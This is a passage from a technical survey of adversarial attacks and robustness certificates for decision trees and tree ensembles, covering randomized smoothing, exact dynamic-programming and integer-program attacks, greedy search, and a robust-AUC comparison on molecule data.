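That order depends on the amount of noise. At α = 0.75, changing x3 alone gives 0.681 and changing x2 alone gives 0.694. Greedy search would then change x3 first and x1 next, matching the exact attack at every radius. So for the same tree and input, greedy search can have a large error at one noise level and none at a slightly different one, and its result does not show which has happened.

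### The same attack without noise

Lee and colleagues define their noise for values of α strictly between 0 and 1, but the recursion still works at α = 1. The weight β is then zero, and the two cases reduce to

adv[i, r] = the smaller of adv[s, r] and adv[o, r − 1]

Going to the child that x points to uses no changes, and crossing to the other child uses one. The entry at the root is the lowest leaf value that the adversary can reach by crossing at most r splits. For the example, the root's entries become 0.9, 0.6, 0 and 0, the same as the exact results for the ordinary tree.

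If each feature appears only once, the number of splits to cross equals the number of features outside their intervals, which is the ℓ0 distance that leaf checking computes. The two exact attacks therefore agree, and a program written for smoothed trees can run the exact attack on an ordinary tree of this kind with α set to 1.

### Why each feature can appear only once

The formula for pred requires only that no feature appear twice on the same path, which is a weaker condition than the attack needs. The noise flips a feature once per copy, so a second test of that feature would have to use the same flipped value. With yes/no features, this condition excludes no useful trees, since repeating a test on the same path adds no information. The formula still holds if a feature appears on two different branches, because each noisy copy goes down only one of them.

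The attack fails in that situation. Suppose the right child in the example tested x2 instead of x3, with everything else the same. Changing x2 alone would then affect both children and lower the output to 0.568. The table counts this as two changes, one on each side, and so overstates the tree's robustness. It gives 0.688 for r = 1, and for r = 2 it gives 0.328 when the true worst case is 0.292.

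The table's value can also be too low. If we keep x2 in both places but swap the leaves under the right child, so that x2 = 0 leads to 0 and x2 = 1 leads to 1, the table gives 0.292 for r = 2. It reaches this value by changing x2 on the left but not on the right, which is impossible because an input has only one value of x2. The true worst case is 0.328. With repeated features, the table's value therefore isn't a reliable bound in either direction.

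A simple fix is to run the dynamic program once for each set of repeated features the adversary could change, using the budget left after those changes. Each run is exact, but k repeated features need up to 2ᵏ runs, so this is practical only when few features repeat.

Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by training trees that satisfy the condition. They build the tree level by level up to a depth limit, and for each new split they search only the features that the tree has not used yet. They also weight each training example by the probability that its noisy copies reach the node. (Their training pseudocode sends a value of 1 to the left with probability α, while the prediction formula sends it to the right, so an implementer has to pick one convention.)

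How much this restricts the tree depends on the number of features. With the 1,024 features of the molecule data, a full tree can be ten levels deep, because that takes 1,023 tests. With eight yes/no features, it could have only three full levels. The exact attack therefore works only on a limited class of trees, and on some datasets the restriction could greatly reduce accuracy.

### A certificate that ignores the tree

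Most work on random smoothing uses a much more general method, because most classifiers have no structure that makes an exact attack feasible. Lee and colleagues also derive a version of this method for discrete features (their Lemma 2). It assumes nothing about the classifier beyond its clean output p. Given p, the noise level and a radius, it finds the lowest output that any classifier with that clean output could have after the adversary's changes.

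If one feature of the input x is changed to give x̄, only that feature matters when comparing the noisy copies of the two inputs, because the noise affects all the other features in the same way.

| Value of the changed feature in the noisy copy | Probability starting from x | Probability starting from x̄ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| as in x | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| as in x̄ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |

The most vulnerable classifier returns 1 mainly on copies that are common when the input is x and rare when it is x̄. Its clean output must be 0.832. Always returning 1 on copies in the top row provides 0.8 of this and contributes 0.2 after the change. The remaining 0.032 must come from the bottom row, where copies are four times as likely under x̄ as under x, so it contributes 0.128 after the change. The total after the change is 0.328, and no classifier with a clean output of 0.832 can fall below that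 after one change at this noise level.

For larger radii, the calculation groups the noisy copies by j, the number of the r changed features that the noise has flipped. The ratio for each group is (α/β)^(r − 2j). The classifier again uses the groups with the highest ratio first, until their total probability reaches p. This gives 0.232 at r = 2 and 0.088 at r = 3.

The exact worst case for two changes is also 0.328, but this is a coincidence. If the first leaf were worth 0.95 instead of 0.9, the general certificate for one change would be 0.456 and the exact worst case for two changes would be 0.336.

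With a decision threshold of 0.5, the three methods disagree about how many changes the prediction survives:

| Method | Output at r = 1 | Output at r = 2 | Output at r = 3 | Largest radius with the output above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General certificate | 0.328 | 0.232 | 0.088 | 0 |
| Exact attack | 0.688 | 0.328 | 0.292 | 1 |
| Greedy search | 0.688 | 0.568 | 0.292 | 2 |

Every single change leaves the prediction at class 1, but some pair of changes flips it, so r* is 2 and at most one change is safe. The certificate is valid but does not guarantee the prediction against even one change. Greedy search gives an r* of 3, which wrongly suggests that any two changes are safe.

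The general certificate can't be improved without more information about the classifier. At r = 1, a classifier that returns 1 when the changed feature is 0 and 0.16 when it is 1 has a smoothed output of exactly 0.832 on the clean input, which falls to exactly 0.328 when the feature is changed. This classifier is a tree with a single split, so knowing only that the model is a tree with no repeated features would not raise the bound at r = 1, although Lee and colleagues present their dynamic program as an example of how assumptions about the type of classifier can tighten a certificate. The improvement from 0.328 to 0.688 comes from using this particular tree's splits and leaf values.

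The difference is about as large on real data. For the smoothed tree in their molecule experiment, Lee and colleagues found that the exact worst output was higher than the general bound by 0.358 on average at r = 1 and by 0.402 at r = 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, gaps this large often put the exact value above a threshold and the bound below it.

The general certificate has the advantage of being reusable. It sets a minimum clean output for each radius, and any classifier whose clean output exceeds that minimum has the guarantee. For yes/no features with α = 0.8, the minimums are 0.875, 0.969 and 0.992 for one, two and three changes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the equivalent property for Gaussian noise, where the bound depends only on the clean probability, the noise level and the radius, so smoothing can be applied to any classifier without modification.

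Computing the minimums can be slow when features have many possible values. For full-size colour photographs, Lee and colleagues needed about four days for each combination of α and r, because they had to use very large integers to handle probabilities too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. For the black-and-white digits, each combination took less than a second.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a sharper calculation for classifiers that return only 0 or 1. The most vulnerable classifier can no longer return a value like 0.16, so it must accept or reject each noisy copy as a whole. Finding the worst case then becomes a knapsack problem (choosing whole items to meet a total), which the paper solves exactly by dynamic programming.

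The restriction doesn't always help. With the example's numbers, a classifier that returns 1 on the four inputs with x1 = 0 and on (1,1,0), and 0 on the rest, also has a clean output of 0.832, which falls to 0.328 when x1 changes. The method gives the exact result for the worst classifier consistent with p, while the tree program gives the exact result for the worst input to a known classifier, so the two are not interchangeable. The paper adds that its program generally requires too much computation at the scale of a language model.

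### Exact outputs for larger smoothed models

Later work on smoothed trees has extended the calculation of the clean output much further than it has extended the exact attack. The main example is *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022), which smooths an ensemble of decision stumps, or trees with one split. The stumps use numerical features, and the noise is continuous, such as a Gaussian. The smoothed output is the probability that the ensemble's average is above 0.5 on a noisy copy of the input.

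The usual way to estimate such a probability is to sample. A typical certificate takes 100,000 noisy copies per input and holds only with a stated level of confidence. Horváth and colleagues calculate the probability exactly instead:

1. Group the stumps by feature. All the stumps that test the same feature add up to one step function of that feature.
2. For each feature, use the noise distribution to work out the probability of landing on each step.
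3. Go through the features one at a time, keeping a table of every possible running total and its probability.

For example, suppose one feature contributes 0 or 1 to the total with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and another contributes 0 or 2 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The totals 0, 1, 2 and 3 then have probabilities 0.12, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.42. If class 1 requires a total above 1.5, its probability is 0.6. To keep the number of possible totals from growing too large, the method rounds the leaf values to a grid, typically of 100 steps, and the result is exact for the rounded model.

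This dynamic program computes the output for one input, whereas the one by Lee and colleagues searches for the worst input. To get a radius, Horváth and colleagues put the output into the general formula for the noise they used. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the certified ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the two-feature example, p = 0.6 gives a radius of about 0.25σ. Their certificates are deterministic and valid, but like Lemma 2 they use only p, so the true distance may be larger. The formula gives the exact distance for a single stump with outputs 0 and 1, because a single threshold is the worst case for Gaussian noise.

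Calculating p exactly instead of estimating it by sampling still increases the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, a test at the usual 99.9% confidence level can only establish that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. On a task separating handwritten 1s from 5s, the exact calculation raised the average certified radius by 33.1% compared with sampling, entirely because it gave a better value of p. It took less than a thousandth of a second per input.

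Their best-known comparison is harder to interpret. On separating 2s from 6s, they certify 89.6% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.8, whereas Wang and colleagues had certified 23.0% for an ensemble of unsmoothed stumps. The two teams trained different models and used different certificates, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from a more robust model and how much from a tighter bound.

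In the appendix, Horváth and colleagues handle repeated features by combining all the tests on a path into one interval per feature, as leaf checking does, and multiplying the probabilities that each noisy feature falls in its interval. (The Gaussian version of the formula has Φ⁻¹ where it should have Φ.) This gives the exact output of any smoothed tree, and of any ensemble in which no two trees share a feature. But it doesn't give an exact attack. With continuous features, an adversary divides a continuous amount of change among the features, not a whole number of changes, so a table indexed by r = 0, 1, 2 and so on can't cover every option.

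The same paper computes the exact worst case only for categorical features, which it leaves unsmoothed. Each of these features adds to the ensemble's total independently of the others, so greedily picking the r features with the largest harmful effects gives the true worst case. The combined guarantee is still only a lower bound, because the part for numerical features comes from the general formula.

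No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to build directly on the exact attack on smoothed trees. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) develops a joint certificate for numerical and categorical changes, but its test on census data uses a linear classifier. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) smooths a boosted tree ensemble trained on randomly altered copies of the data.

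Training with noise appears to be essential. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that tree ensembles trained without noise are unstable under any input noise. Horváth and colleagues saw the same effect on the breast-cancer data, where stumps trained on clean data classified only 26.3% of the test inputs correctly after smoothing, compared with 100% for stumps trained for the noise. Any difference between the results of an exact attack on a smoothed tree and on an ordinary tree therefore combines the effects of the noise and of the different training procedure.

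## A published comparison that used a different attack for each model

Exact attacks exist for both smoothed and ordinary trees, so a comparison between them can use an exact attack on each. In *A Stratified Approach to Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, the first version of their paper on smoothing, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) instead attacked a smoothed tree with their exact dynamic program and an ordinary tree with a greedy search. They found the smoothed tree more robust, even though the mismatch favoured the ordinary tree, since a greedy search can miss attacks that an exact one would find.

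### The molecules and the two trees

The experiment uses the Bace dataset of 1,513 molecules, each labelled by whether it inhibits β-secretase 1, an enzyme that researchers have targeted with Alzheimer's drugs. A Morgan fingerprint of 1,024 yes/no features describes each molecule.

Lee and colleagues used 80% of the molecules for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% (about 151 molecules) for testing. They divided the data by scaffold, the core framework of rings and links in a molecule, so that no scaffold appears in more than one part. This is harder than a random split because the trees are tested on molecules whose scaffolds were not in the training data. A random split gave similar results.

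They tried depth limits from 6 to 10 for both trees. For the smoothed tree, they also tried five values between 0.7 and 0.9 for α, the probability that the noise leaves a feature unchanged. The best settings were a depth of 10 for both trees and an α of 0.8. Ten was the largest depth they tried, so a deeper ordinary tree might have done better. The smoothed tree could not have grown much deeper, because it can use each feature only once.

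Lee and colleagues call the comparison an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what difference that makes. But they don't say whether the ordinary tree was also limited to using each feature once. If it wasn't, the two trees differed in that restriction as well as in the noise.

### Robust AUC

Chemists usually judge this kind of prediction by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks molecules. AUC is an average over every possible pair of one positive and one negative molecule. A pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher score, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random scores get about 0.5.

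AUC has no decision threshold, so an adversary can lower it without flipping any prediction, by moving a positive molecule's score below a negative one's. Lee and colleagues therefore define robust AUC as the lowest AUC an adversary can cause within two limits, the radius r for each molecule and the share of the test molecules that the adversary may alter.

Finding it takes two steps. The first is to find the worst change for each molecule separately, which means the lowest score for a positive and the highest for a negative. This works because lowering a positive's score can put a correctly ordered pair in the wrong order but can never correct a wrong one, whatever scores the other molecules have. An adversary that alters a positive molecule therefore loses nothing by lowering its score as far as possible.

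The second step is to choose which molecules to alter, and here they do affect each other. Suppose a test set has only four molecules, with these invented scores:

| Molecule | Original score | Worst score within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Positive 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Negative 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Negative 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The original AUC is 1. Altering Positive 1 alone doesn't change it, because its new score of 0.65 is still above both negatives. Altering either Positive 2 or Negative 1 alone puts one of the four pairs in the wrong order and lowers AUC to 0.75. With two alterations allowed, the most damaging choice is Positive 1 and Negative 1, because Negative 1 then outranks both positives and AUC falls to 0.5. A greedy attack could start with Positive 2, since no other single alteration lowers AUC more, but then altering a second molecule would not bring AUC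 below 0.75.

To avoid this, Lee and colleagues write the adversary's choice of molecules as an integer program. Each test molecule gets a variable equal to 1 if the adversary alters it and 0 if not, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the number of molecules the adversary may alter. Each pair has four possible results, depending on whether the adversary alters both molecules, only the positive, only the negative or neither. The program minimises the total over all pairs, and a standard solver such as Gurobi can find the exact minimum.

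The second step is the same for both trees, so only the first step treats them differently. In that step, the dynamic program used on the smoothed tree is guaranteed to find the worst score, while the greedy search used on the ordinary tree may not.

### Why the greedy search did no harm here

A greedy search that misses the worst change leaves some positive scores too high or some negative scores too low. Either error can only raise the AUC, whichever molecules the adversary then alters. For any radius and share of altered molecules, this gives:

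true robust AUC of the ordinary tree ≤ measured robust AUC of the ordinary tree

The smoothed tree's measured and true values are the same. Lee and colleagues report that the smoothed tree was consistently more robust, so its true value was above the ordinary tree's measured value, which was at or above the ordinary tree's true value. The smoothed tree was therefore more robust however poor the greedy search was. A poor search could only have made the measured margin smaller than the true one.

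Lee and colleagues found that a single change to one of these molecules always moved the ordinary tree's score to 0 if the molecule was positive and to 1 if it was negative. Scores cannot go beyond 0 and 1, so no attack could have done better than the greedy search, even at a larger radius. If the adversary may alter every test molecule, all the positives score 0 and all the negatives score 1, so the robust AUC is 0. The "guaranteed AUC" caption is therefore justified for the ordinary tree, although the greedy search itself provides no guarantee.

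The same fact explains why the ordinary tree's curves are identical at every radius. A flat curve can also mean that the search got stuck. On the three-feature tree, before smoothing, greedy search returned 0.6 at radii 1, 2 and 3 for this reason, although the true worst output had dropped to 0. A reader needs the altered scores as well as the curve to tell whether a search finished or got stuck.

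The tree's depth and small training set help explain why one change was enough. A molecule's path through a tree of depth ten has up to ten tests, so an adversary choosing one feature to flip can reach up to ten other leaves, and only one of them has to be suitable. The tree can have up to 1,024 leaves but was trained on only about 1,210 molecules, and a leaf with very few molecules often contains just one class, which gives it a score of exactly 0 or 1.

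An exact attack on the ordinary tree would still have been easy, since leaf checking would have taken at most 10,240 comparisons per molecule, or about 1.5 million for the whole test set. The exact attack would have produced the same curves, and readers would not have had to check whether the greedy search was good enough.

### If the attacks had been the other way round

Suppose Lee and colleagues had used the greedy search on the smoothed tree and an exact attack on the ordinary one. The smoothed tree's curves would have been at or above their true position, so it would still have ranked above the ordinary tree, possibly by a wider margin. But the experiment would no longer have been evidence for that ranking, because the greedy search could have produced the same lead by missing the worst changes.

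Using a different attack for each model can reverse their ranking. After two changes, the smoothed three-feature tree's worst output is 0.328, but the worst that greedy search finds is 0.568. A second model whose exact worst output on the same input is 0.4 would be more robust, but a comparison that used greedy search on the smoothed tree and an exact attack on the second model would rank the smoothed tree higher.

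Whether a measured win is a real one depends on the method used for each model:

| Method for the model that wins | Method for the model that loses | Does the measured win prove a real one? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attack | Exact attack | Yes |
| Exact attack | Greedy attack | Yes, though the true margin may be larger |
| Certificate | Exact or greedy attack | Yes, though the true margin may be larger |
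| Greedy attack | Exact attack | No |
| Greedy attack | Greedy attack | No |

Using the same greedy attack on both models, as in the last row, can rank them wrongly even though it seems fair, because the attack's error may be small on one model and large on the other. This happened with the diabetes and ionosphere trees, where the greedy attack reversed the ranking. The Bace comparison, in the second row, used a different attack on each model, but its conclusion is more secure than if it had used greedy search on both.

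### The gap that the experiment leaves unmeasured

Lee and colleagues do not report a greedy attack on the smoothed tree, so their experiment does not measure how far greedy search falls short of the exact attack. For the ordinary tree, the gap must have been zero, because the greedy search reached the limit of the scale. For the smoothed tree, the gap could be zero or larger. The three-feature example proves that a gap is possible, but not that gaps are common in trees of depth ten trained on real molecules.

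Measuring it would take little computing. On a full tree of this depth, the exact attack for two changes needs about 9,200 combinations per molecule. A simple greedy search that recomputed the whole output for every candidate feature would need about a million node calculations for its first change alone. The exact attack takes less computing here, so the only reason to run the greedy one would be to see how often it fails.

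Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to guess how the original greedy search worked. The paper's appendices describe the dynamic program, the training method and the integer program, but the paper describes the attack on the ordinary tree only as "a greedy search". That could mean changing one feature at a time, or something closer to the leaf search by Papernot and colleagues. Lee and colleagues have published the code for their two image experiments and offer the tree code on request by email. A software index that checked the repository in May 2024 listed its last change as November 2019.

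The missing description doesn't affect the Bace result, because any version of the search whose altered scores reached 0 and 1 would give the same curves. It would matter on a dataset where the altered scores stopped between 0 and 1.

Another limitation is that the ordinary tree was not trained for robustness, so the experiment does not show how smoothing compares with the robust training of Chen and colleagues. A conference reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper suggested that there may be better ways to certify trees than random smoothing, and questioned the rule that each feature can appear only once.

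The adversary is also somewhat unrealistic because it can flip any fingerprint entry independently. In a real molecule, substructures overlap, and adding or removing an atom usually changes several entries at once. Some of the altered fingerprints may not match any possible molecule. An attack restricted to real molecules couldn't do more damage than the one in the experiment, but the restriction might protect one tree more than the other.

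### How loose the general certificate is

The experiment does measure how far the general certificate falls below the true value. Lee and colleagues calculated an average shortfall on the training molecules of 0.358 for one change and 0.402 for two. Those figures also limit how much damage the exact attack did. At α = 0.8, the general certificate never allows the score to fall by more than 0.6 after one or two changes. This limit is 0.8 − 0.2 for one change and 0.64 − 0.04 for two, where 0.64 is the probability that the noise leaves both changed features alone and 0.04 is the probability that it flips both. If the certificate was too low by 0.402 on average, the real fall after two changes averaged at most 0.198. The average fall after one change cannot have been larger, since an adversary allowed two changes can choose to make only one.

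By comparison, one change always moved the ordinary tree's score to the end of the scale. However, the falls exaggerate the difference between the models, because smoothing also pulls the scores closer together. For a leaf at depth ten, only 0.8¹⁰ of the noisy copies, about 11%, follow the original molecule to that leaf, and the rest of the score comes from other leaves. When many molecules have similar scores, a fall of 0.2 can move one of them below many others. Robust AUC is a better measure here than the average fall, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

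The general certificate's looseness was measured differently for the trees and for the neural network that Lee and colleagues trained on black-and-white digits. The tree figures are average errors in a probability, while the network figures are shares of images on which the certificate and the exhaustive search disagree. On the network, certified accuracy was below the search result by only 0.033 for one changed pixel and 0.152 for two, which makes the certificate look much tighter than it does on the trees. But a loose bound does not affect accuracy if it stays above 0.5, as it can when the clean output is high enough. Certifying one change takes a clean output above 0.875, and the network achieved that for the correct digit on 92.1% of the test images.

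The smoothed tree was less confident. An average error of 0.358 for one change is possible only if the certificate allowed the score to fall by at least that much on average, which rules out an average clean score above about 0.88. So the certificate probably failed to cover many molecules that the exact attack would show to be safe against one change.

The word "exact" also needs a qualification for the network. A 784-pixel image has 307,720 altered versions within two changes, and Lee and colleagues say they searched them all. But a network's smoothed output has to be estimated from random samples, normally 100,000 noisy copies of each input. Using that many samples for every altered version would take about 31 billion runs of the network per image, and they don't explain what they did instead. The search's accuracy figures may therefore contain some sampling error. The certified figures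 use a cautious lower estimate of the clean output, which also accounts for part of the difference.

Another reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper asked them to plot robust AUC under both the exact attack and the general certificate. This would have shown whether the smoothed tree still has the higher robust AUC when it is scored only by the general guarantee. It might not, because for a clean score of 0.8 or less, the certificate for one change is only a quarter of that score. A positive molecule scoring 0.7 would drop to 0.175, close to the 0 it would get from the ordinary tree. If the smoothed tree had won under the certificate, the result would have been as conclusive as its win under the exact attack, but a loss would not have shown which tree was more robust.

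## Exact attacks and guaranteed bounds for tree ensembles

An ensemble's prediction depends on the total of one leaf value from each tree, so an exact attack has to search combinations of leaves for the nearest one whose total has the wrong sign. There are N^K combinations for K trees of N leaves each, which is a number with more than 700 digits for 300 trees of 256 leaves.

### Two trees that constrain each other

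Many of these combinations are impossible. Suppose the lender replaces its tree with a boosted ensemble of two small trees and approves an applicant if the sum of the trees' outputs is positive. Tree 1 has leaves a₁, a₂ and a₃, and tree 2 has b₁, b₂ and b₃.

| Leaf | Income | Credit history | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | any | up to 0.3 | −2 |
| a₂ | up to 0.7 | above 0.3 | 1 |
| a₃ | above 0.7 | above 0.3 | 3 |
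| b₁ | up to 0.5 | up to 0.25 | −1 |
| b₂ | above 0.5 | up to 0.25 | 1.5 |
| b₃ | any | above 0.25 | −2 |

The applicant from the earlier sections, with income 0.4 and credit history 0.2, lands in a₁ and b₁. The total is −3, so the model rejects the applicant.

Leaf checking on each tree separately gives a misleading answer. Leaf a₂ is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, and so is b₂. Together they would total 2.5, which suggests that a change of 0.1 is enough for approval. But a₂ needs a credit history above 0.3 and b₂ needs one of at most 0.25, so no applicant can reach both. Four of the nine combinations fail in this way, leaving five:

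| Leaves | Total | ℓ∞ distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ and b₁ | −3 | 0 |
| a₁ and b₃ | −4 | 0.05 |
| a₁ and b₂ | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| a₂ and b₃ | −1 | 0.1 |
| a₃ and b₃ | 1 | 0.3 |

Only the last one gives approval, so r* is 0.3.

With more trees, it is still easy to check whether a combination of leaves is possible. Chen and colleagues prove in their verification paper that leaf boxes share a region whenever every pair of them overlaps. This works because each box is a set of intervals, one per feature. For any feature, the highest lower limit comes from one leaf and the lowest upper limit from another, and if those two leaves' intervals overlap, the part they share lies inside all the others. The shared region is also a box, so measuring the distance to it is no harder than for a single leaf. The exact attack is difficult because there are so many combinations.

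### Why no fast general method is likely

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed that the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows how to solve any of these problems quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of them. Their proof shows that it is hard to determine whether any input receives a positive total, even with no limit on distance.

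The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into an ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes all m clauses in a list hold, where each clause has a form like "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂". Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true above 0.5. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables in turn. The example clause is false only on the path where x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false. That path's leaf has the value −m, and every other leaf has the value 1.

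The total is m if an input satisfies every clause, and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if it violates any. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive total exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact attack on ensembles would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The trees in this proof have only three levels, so keeping trees shallow does not generally remove the difficulty. However, the proof uses ensembles built to be hard, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that those produced by ordinary training may be easier.

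Exact attacks are also faster when the data has few features. Chen and colleagues show that an exact attack on K trees with n leaves each and d features takes time on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. For 100 trees with 100 leaves each, n^K is 10²⁰⁰, but with only two features (2Kn)^d is 400 million. With 784 features, one for each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit, both quantities are too large for an exact attack to be practical.

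### The integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues write the exact attack as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). In a MILP, a solver minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables limited to whole numbers.

The program has one variable for each split condition, equal to 1 if the altered input meets the condition and 0 if not. In the lending ensemble, h₂₅ and h₃₀ are the variables for a credit history of at most 0.25 and 0.3, and i₅₀ and i₇₀ are the variables for an income of at most 0.5 and 0.7. Trees that contain the same condition share its variable. Each leaf also has a variable, named after the leaf, that equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf.

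| Requirement | Constraints for the two trees |
|---|---|
| Conditions on one feature agree | h₂₅ ≤ h₃₀ and i₅₀ ≤ i₇₀ |
| The input reaches one leaf per tree | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 1 |
| Leaves match the condition at the root | a₁ = h₃₀ and b₁ + b₂ = h₂₅ |
| Leaves match the conditions lower down | a₂ ≤ i₇₀ ≤ 1 − a₃ and b₁ ≤ i₅₀ ≤ 1 − b₂ |
| The prediction flips | −2a₁ + a₂ + 3a₃ − b₁ + 1.5b₂ − 2b₃ ≥ 0 |

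The first row holds because any income that is at most 0.5 is also at most 0.7. The fourth row uses inequalities because the input may never reach the lower node, in which case that node's condition can be true or false.

These constraints rule out the impossible case in which a₂ and b₂ are both 1. Setting a₂ to 1 makes a₁ and therefore h₃₀ equal to 0, while setting b₂ to 1 makes h₂₅ equal to 1, and the first row does not allow h₃₀ to be 0 when h₂₅ is 1.

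The program also needs the distance as a linear expression. As in leaf checking, a feature moves no further than the nearest edge of its new interval, so the distance it moves can take only a few values. For this applicant:

income change = 0.3 − 0.2·i₇₀ − 0.1·i₅₀

history change = 0.1 − 0.05·h₃₀ − 0.05·h₂₅

If income stays at or below 0.5, both of its variables are 1 and the change is 0. The change is 0.1 between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.3 above 0.7. For ℓ1, the solver minimises the sum of the two changes. For ℓ∞, it minimises an extra variable that must be at least as large as each change, which gives 0.3 here. For ℓ2, it minimises the sum of the squared changes, and for ℓ0, the number of features that leave their original interval.

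An analyst can add any other linear rule. For example, a single equation can require that exactly one of several yes/no features be true. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) use this flexibility to attack a detector of spam links on Twitter. They replace the distance with a cost that depends on the feature and the direction of the change, because some changes are easier than their reverse. Removing a signature from malware, for instance, is easier than adding one from Microsoft.

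Solvers usually solve such programs by branch and bound. The solver drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting easier problem, which gives a lower bound on the distance. It then creates two branches, fixing one variable at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, repeats the process in each, and discards any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best solution found so far.

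The first lower bound can be far below the exact distance. For the applicant it is 0.12, because the solver can place the input 40% in a₃ and 40% in b₂, although no input can reach both. When Chen and colleagues used this bound alone on an ensemble that separates handwritten 2s from 6s, it averaged 0.016, compared with 0.057 for the exact distance. With bounds this weak, the solver can discard few branches early, which is probably one reason it takes so long on large models.

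### How long the exact attack takes

Zhang and colleagues timed the integer program on ordinary boosted ensembles, using the commercial solver Gurobi with 20 threads. These are the average times per input for ℓ∞:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Depth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.013 seconds |
| diabetes | 8 | 20 | 5 | 0.084 seconds |
| ijcnn | 22 | 60 | 8 | 6.6 seconds |
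| webspam | 254 | 100 | 8 | 27.5 seconds |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s only | 784 | 1,000 | 4 | 28.7 seconds |
| MNIST | 784 | 400 | 8 | 375 seconds |
| covtype | 54 | 160 | 8 | 10 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 400 | 8 | 15 minutes |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 8 | 52 minutes |

For models with more than two classes, the tree count includes only the trees for the two classes that the attack compares. Testing 500 inputs from HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, would take about 18 days at 52 minutes each, so Zhang and colleagues used 50 inputs for the four slowest models.

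The number of trees is a poor guide to solving time. The model with the most trees in the table, 1,000, takes less than half a minute, partly because its trees have depth four and so at most 16 leaves each. The total number of leaves does not fully explain the times either, since the MNIST model can have more leaves than the HIGGS model but takes an eighth of the time. HIGGS is slower possibly because it has only 28 features, so its trees must place many thresholds on each one and the solver has more interactions between trees to sort out.

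The average time also depends on the choice of distance. Under ℓ2, it falls from 375 to 32.5 seconds for MNIST and from 15 minutes to 49 seconds for Fashion-MNIST.

Random forests were much faster in the same experiments. A forest for HIGGS with the same number of trees and the same depth took 20.9 seconds per input instead of 52 minutes. But *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports in 2025 that boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests. The two studies measured different things, since the 2025 paper timed the yes/no question at a fixed radius and compared several robust training methods. It also notes that differences in the depth and number of trees may explain some of the variation.

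Robust training often makes a large model harder to attack exactly. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average time rose to 20 minutes for a robustly trained MNIST model and 74 minutes for Fashion-MNIST. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model of 1,000 trees on altered digits, and the solver was still running after a day on a six-core machine. They therefore gave it the result of a fast greedy attack as a starting point, stopped it after an hour and reported the best change it had found. The size of that change is only an upper limit on r*, even though it comes from an exact method.

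Recent work does not seem to have removed this limit. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and finds that time grows exponentially with model size. On a single dataset, models from the slowest training method took about 100 times as long to verify as those from the fastest.

### Ensembles with an easier structure

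Some ensembles are simple enough that no search through combinations is needed. The simplest are boosted decision stumps (one-split trees), which add up to one step function per feature. Because each feature can change independently under ℓ∞, Andriushchenko and Hein find the worst position for each feature separately and add the results to get the exact worst total.

The worst-case value of a feature can lie inside the permitted range rather than at either end. If a feature adds 1 to the total between 0.45 and 0.5 and nothing elsewhere, an adversary who wants a higher total has to choose a value in that interval. The attack must therefore check every step within the permitted range. Sorting the thresholds for this takes O(T log T) time for T stumps, so the attack is practical even with a thousand stumps. The same calculation can also find the smallest successful change.

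This shortcut fails under ℓ1 and ℓ2 because the features then share one budget. Suppose an adversary has an ℓ1 budget of 0.4 and three useful changes:

| Feature | Size of change needed | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 5 |
| Second | 0.2 | 3 |
| Third | 0.2 | 3 |

The best choice is the second and third, with a combined effect of 6, although the first has the largest effect for its size. This is the knapsack problem again, and Wang and colleagues use it to prove that the exact attack on stumps is NP-complete for every ℓp distance with finite p above 0. The ℓ0 case is easy because every changed feature adds the same amount to the distance, so the adversary takes the r largest effects.

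Wang and colleagues use dynamic programming for stumps under the harder distances to compute a certificate in polynomial time rather than the exact distance. The standard knapsack method stores the best effect for each level of the budget, so its running time depends on how finely the budget is divided. A coarser division is faster, but the result is a certificate only if the rounding favours the adversary.

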